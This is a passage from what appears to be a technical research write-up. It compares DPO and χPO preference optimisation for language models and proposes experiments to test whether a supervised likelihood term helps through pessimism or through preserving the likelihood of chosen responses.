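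Cen and colleagues don't report how likely the chosen responses were, so we can only infer the mechanism from the bandit result. In this model, a response loses probability because the comparisons favor others. If they favor the wrong ones because a poor response won by luck, that is the kind of error pessimism is meant to correct. The result therefore weakly supports pessimism, but a larger $\beta$ might have helped just as much.

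Dividing the ten responses into five pairs, so that each response appears only once, would remove the ambiguity about displacement. All five implicit reward gaps start at zero. If every update uses all the pairs, the gaps grow at the same rate and every chosen response gains probability at each small step. Any benefit from the term would then have to come from something other than repairing displacement. Cen and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 responses whose probabilities depended on shared features, and the term helped there too. Running both kinds of model on the same rewards and comparisons would show how much sharing parameters adds to the benefit.

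### Supplying pessimism through χPO

To supply pessimism without a likelihood term, an experimenter can use χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues. Let $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's current probability to its starting probability. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$. χPO replaces the logarithm with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and limits the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range. The new function comes from adding a second penalty to the original RLHF problem, the χ² divergence, which grows with the average of $z$ over the model's own responses. A response that the reference model rarely gives provides little data about its own reward, so this penalty is largest where the learned reward is least reliable.

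The table gives the change in implicit reward, in units of $\beta$, that goes with a change in a response's probability.

| Change in probability | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 103.6 |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −5.6 |

A large rise in probability therefore needs a much larger reward under χPO than under DPO, while a large fall needs nearly the same reward under both. If true rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under DPO's penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under χPO's penalty, the maximum factor is on the order of $1+R/\beta$. At $R/\beta=10$, the two factors are about 22,000 and 11.

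χPO does little to prevent displacement. On a single pair, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

$$(1+z_w)\|g_w\|^2-(1+z_l)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, and the chosen response loses probability under the same condition as in DPO. If the chosen response has dropped to half its starting probability and the rejected one to a tenth, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle/\|g_w\|^2$ must exceed 1.36 for the chosen response to keep falling. This gives the chosen response some protection, which disappears once both responses have become very unlikely. So if adding the likelihood term to χPO still helps, likelihood preservation is the better explanation.

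Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit TL;DR, using three seeds and measuring win rates at the end of training.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses at the smaller $\beta$ and χPO doesn't, as expected if very large rises in probability cause the damage. But at their best settings the two methods differ by only 0.7 points, less than either one's standard error. χPO also initially behaves like DPO with $\beta$ doubled, because $\phi$ changes twice as fast as the logarithm at $z=1$, so some of its advantage may come from staying closer to the reference model. The main results don't include χPO with the likelihood term, so they don't show whether the term helps by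 preserving likelihood.

Another difficulty with using χPO as a substitute is that its loss, like DPO's, contains only the responses in the data. The guarantee extends to other responses because the theory assumes a limit on how much the implicit rewards of two responses can differ under any policy considered. With $\beta=1$ and a limit of 2, the probability of the unseen response c in the three-response example can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.20 under χPO, compared with 0.45 under DPO. But a neural network need not satisfy this limit, and without it both losses leave the probability of c undetermined. Before adding the supervised likelihood term, the experimenter should therefore use the gold reward to check that the χPO model no longer overrates its own poorly covered responses. If it still does, the term could help by adding the pessimism that χPO failed to provide.

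### Combining the two changes

One experiment can combine the removal test and the substitution test. It uses four versions of the objective, DPO and χPO each with and without a floor on the likelihood of the chosen responses, and trains each version with and without the supervised likelihood term. Running these eight configurations with four seeds each takes 32 runs after tuning. The table gives the expected benefit of adding the term, at equal KL divergence from the reference model.

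| | No floor | Floor at the starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Both: benefit | Pessimism: some benefit. Preservation: little |
| χPO | Pessimism: little. Preservation: benefit | Both: little |

The version with both χPO and the floor is a useful control, because a clear benefit from adding the supervised term there would point to imitation or some other cause. A missing benefit is harder to interpret, because the floor or χPO may already have brought the model close to the best reward it can reach. The experiment therefore needs a task on which all four versions leave room for improvement.

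### Quality and chosen likelihood in published runs

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined how response quality varies with the likelihood of chosen responses. They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters and used a reward model to compare their answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. On UltraFeedback, they tested every combination of three values of $\beta$ and four weights for the likelihood term. Where the term hardly changed the likelihood of chosen responses, it hardly changed the win probability either. The 35-billion-parameter model behaved similarly on a second, proprietary dataset.

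This result fits both explanations when the anchors are the chosen responses. The term seems to need a change in likelihood to work, as preservation predicts, but pessimism predicts the same thing because its penalty depends only on the likelihood of those responses. The weight was probably too small to matter next to DPO's own gradient.

Shi and colleagues also found that win probability was highest at moderate values of the chosen likelihood. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the relationship with about a quarter less error than a straight line. This contradicts the simplest form of preservation, in which a higher chosen likelihood is always better. It is compatible with the narrower claim that only harmful displacement matters, and also with pessimism, since too much caution rules out good responses. But on factual questions, scores rose with the chosen likelihood. This fits the preservation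 account because factual questions, like math problems, have few correct answers.

The same experiments suggest a way to detect when displacement becomes harmful. Early in DPO training, the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens became more even. Later the trend reversed, and the win probability often began to fall at about the same time. Shi and colleagues think the reversal occurs when tokens from the chosen responses have become less likely than competing tokens.

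The outlier tokens that Im and colleagues found may explain why quality can improve while chosen likelihood falls. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically about 10. A fall of 10 on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, yet the model may still write almost the same answer with a different word at that point. The log-probability of a whole response can therefore greatly overstate the damage, which weakens any argument for preservation based on it alone. In a math solution, though, the affected token might determine the answer, so an experimenter needs to check what the model now writes in its place.

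They also compared several remedies on three models, including their own method, N-DPO, which penalizes changes in a pair's combined probability. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
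| DPO with the likelihood term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

Both methods that raise the likelihood of the chosen response did worse than plain DPO on every model. But the Llama result for the likelihood term looks like a failed run. That model's implicit reward ranked only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so the term had probably overwhelmed the preference loss. The term did better on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, where it raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points over the reference model, while DPO lowered it by 2.8.

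N-DPO kept Llama's likelihood of the chosen responses nearly constant and outperformed DPO on all three models. This is consistent with the preservation explanation, which predicts that other ways of maintaining that likelihood should also work. But N-DPO also keeps the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses constant, which limits how much probability can move to unseen responses, so it may add pessimism too.

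*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model over several rounds on its own fresh responses. It modified DPO to require a larger gap on pairs where the reference model already favored the chosen response. With this change, quality also rose even though both chosen and rejected responses became less likely. Adding the likelihood term to ordinary DPO had only a marginal effect, but adding it to the modified loss largely stopped the decline in likelihood and gave better results for a given response length.

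If a positive likelihood term works through pessimism, it should help little when labels are collected afresh in every round. The result for ordinary DPO fits this prediction, but the gain with the modified loss fits likelihood preservation better. However, that gain appears in a comparison of models whose responses are equally long, and response length is a result of training.

### Setting the likelihood in advance

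Comparing runs that happen to end with the same chosen likelihood, to see whether the term does anything besides preserve likelihood, has the same flaw. Chosen responses usually lose probability faster without the term, so a run without it that ends at the same likelihood as a run with it has probably had fewer steps, a larger $\beta$ or a lower learning rate. Each of those affects quality in other ways.

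Suppose, as a made-up example, that $s$ units of training lower the chosen log-probability by $10s$, and that the supervised likelihood term raises it by 6. Quality rises by $4s$ as the model learns the preferences and falls by 0.5 for each unit of chosen log-probability lost, so the term improves quality only by preserving likelihood. The runs below have the same chosen log-probability.

| | Training $s$ | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in quality |
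|---|---|---|---|
| Without the term | 1 | −10 | −1.0 |
| With the term | 1.6 | −10 | +1.4 |

At equal likelihood, the run with the term scores 2.4 points higher entirely because of the extra training, but an analyst might credit the difference to pessimism. If extra training lowered quality instead, the same comparison could hide a real benefit from pessimism. Giving all runs identical settings doesn't solve the problem, because a run without the term that still matched the others' likelihood would be unusual, and whatever made it unusual may also have affected its quality.

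The experimenter should instead randomly assign each run a target for the average log-probability of the chosen responses before training begins. One group might have a target 20 below the starting value, another the starting value itself, and a third 10 above it. A penalty whose weight adjusts during training can keep each run on target. Because the targets are random, differences in gold reward between the groups show the effect of changing the likelihood in this way.

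Adding the usual likelihood term to these runs would have no effect, whichever explanation is right. These runs hold the average chosen log-probability fixed, so the term would be constant, and the adjustable penalty would cancel its effect on training. The term has to use other anchor responses that the data cover, such as samples from the reference model. If it then raises the gold reward at the same chosen likelihood and KL divergence, likelihood preservation cannot explain the gain.

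A run can also meet its target for average log-probability even though one token has become much less likely. For example, raising the log-probabilities of 200 tokens by 0.05 each offsets a fall of 10 in a single token, so the outlier that Im and colleagues describe remains. A separate limit on how far any one token's log-probability may fall would prevent this.
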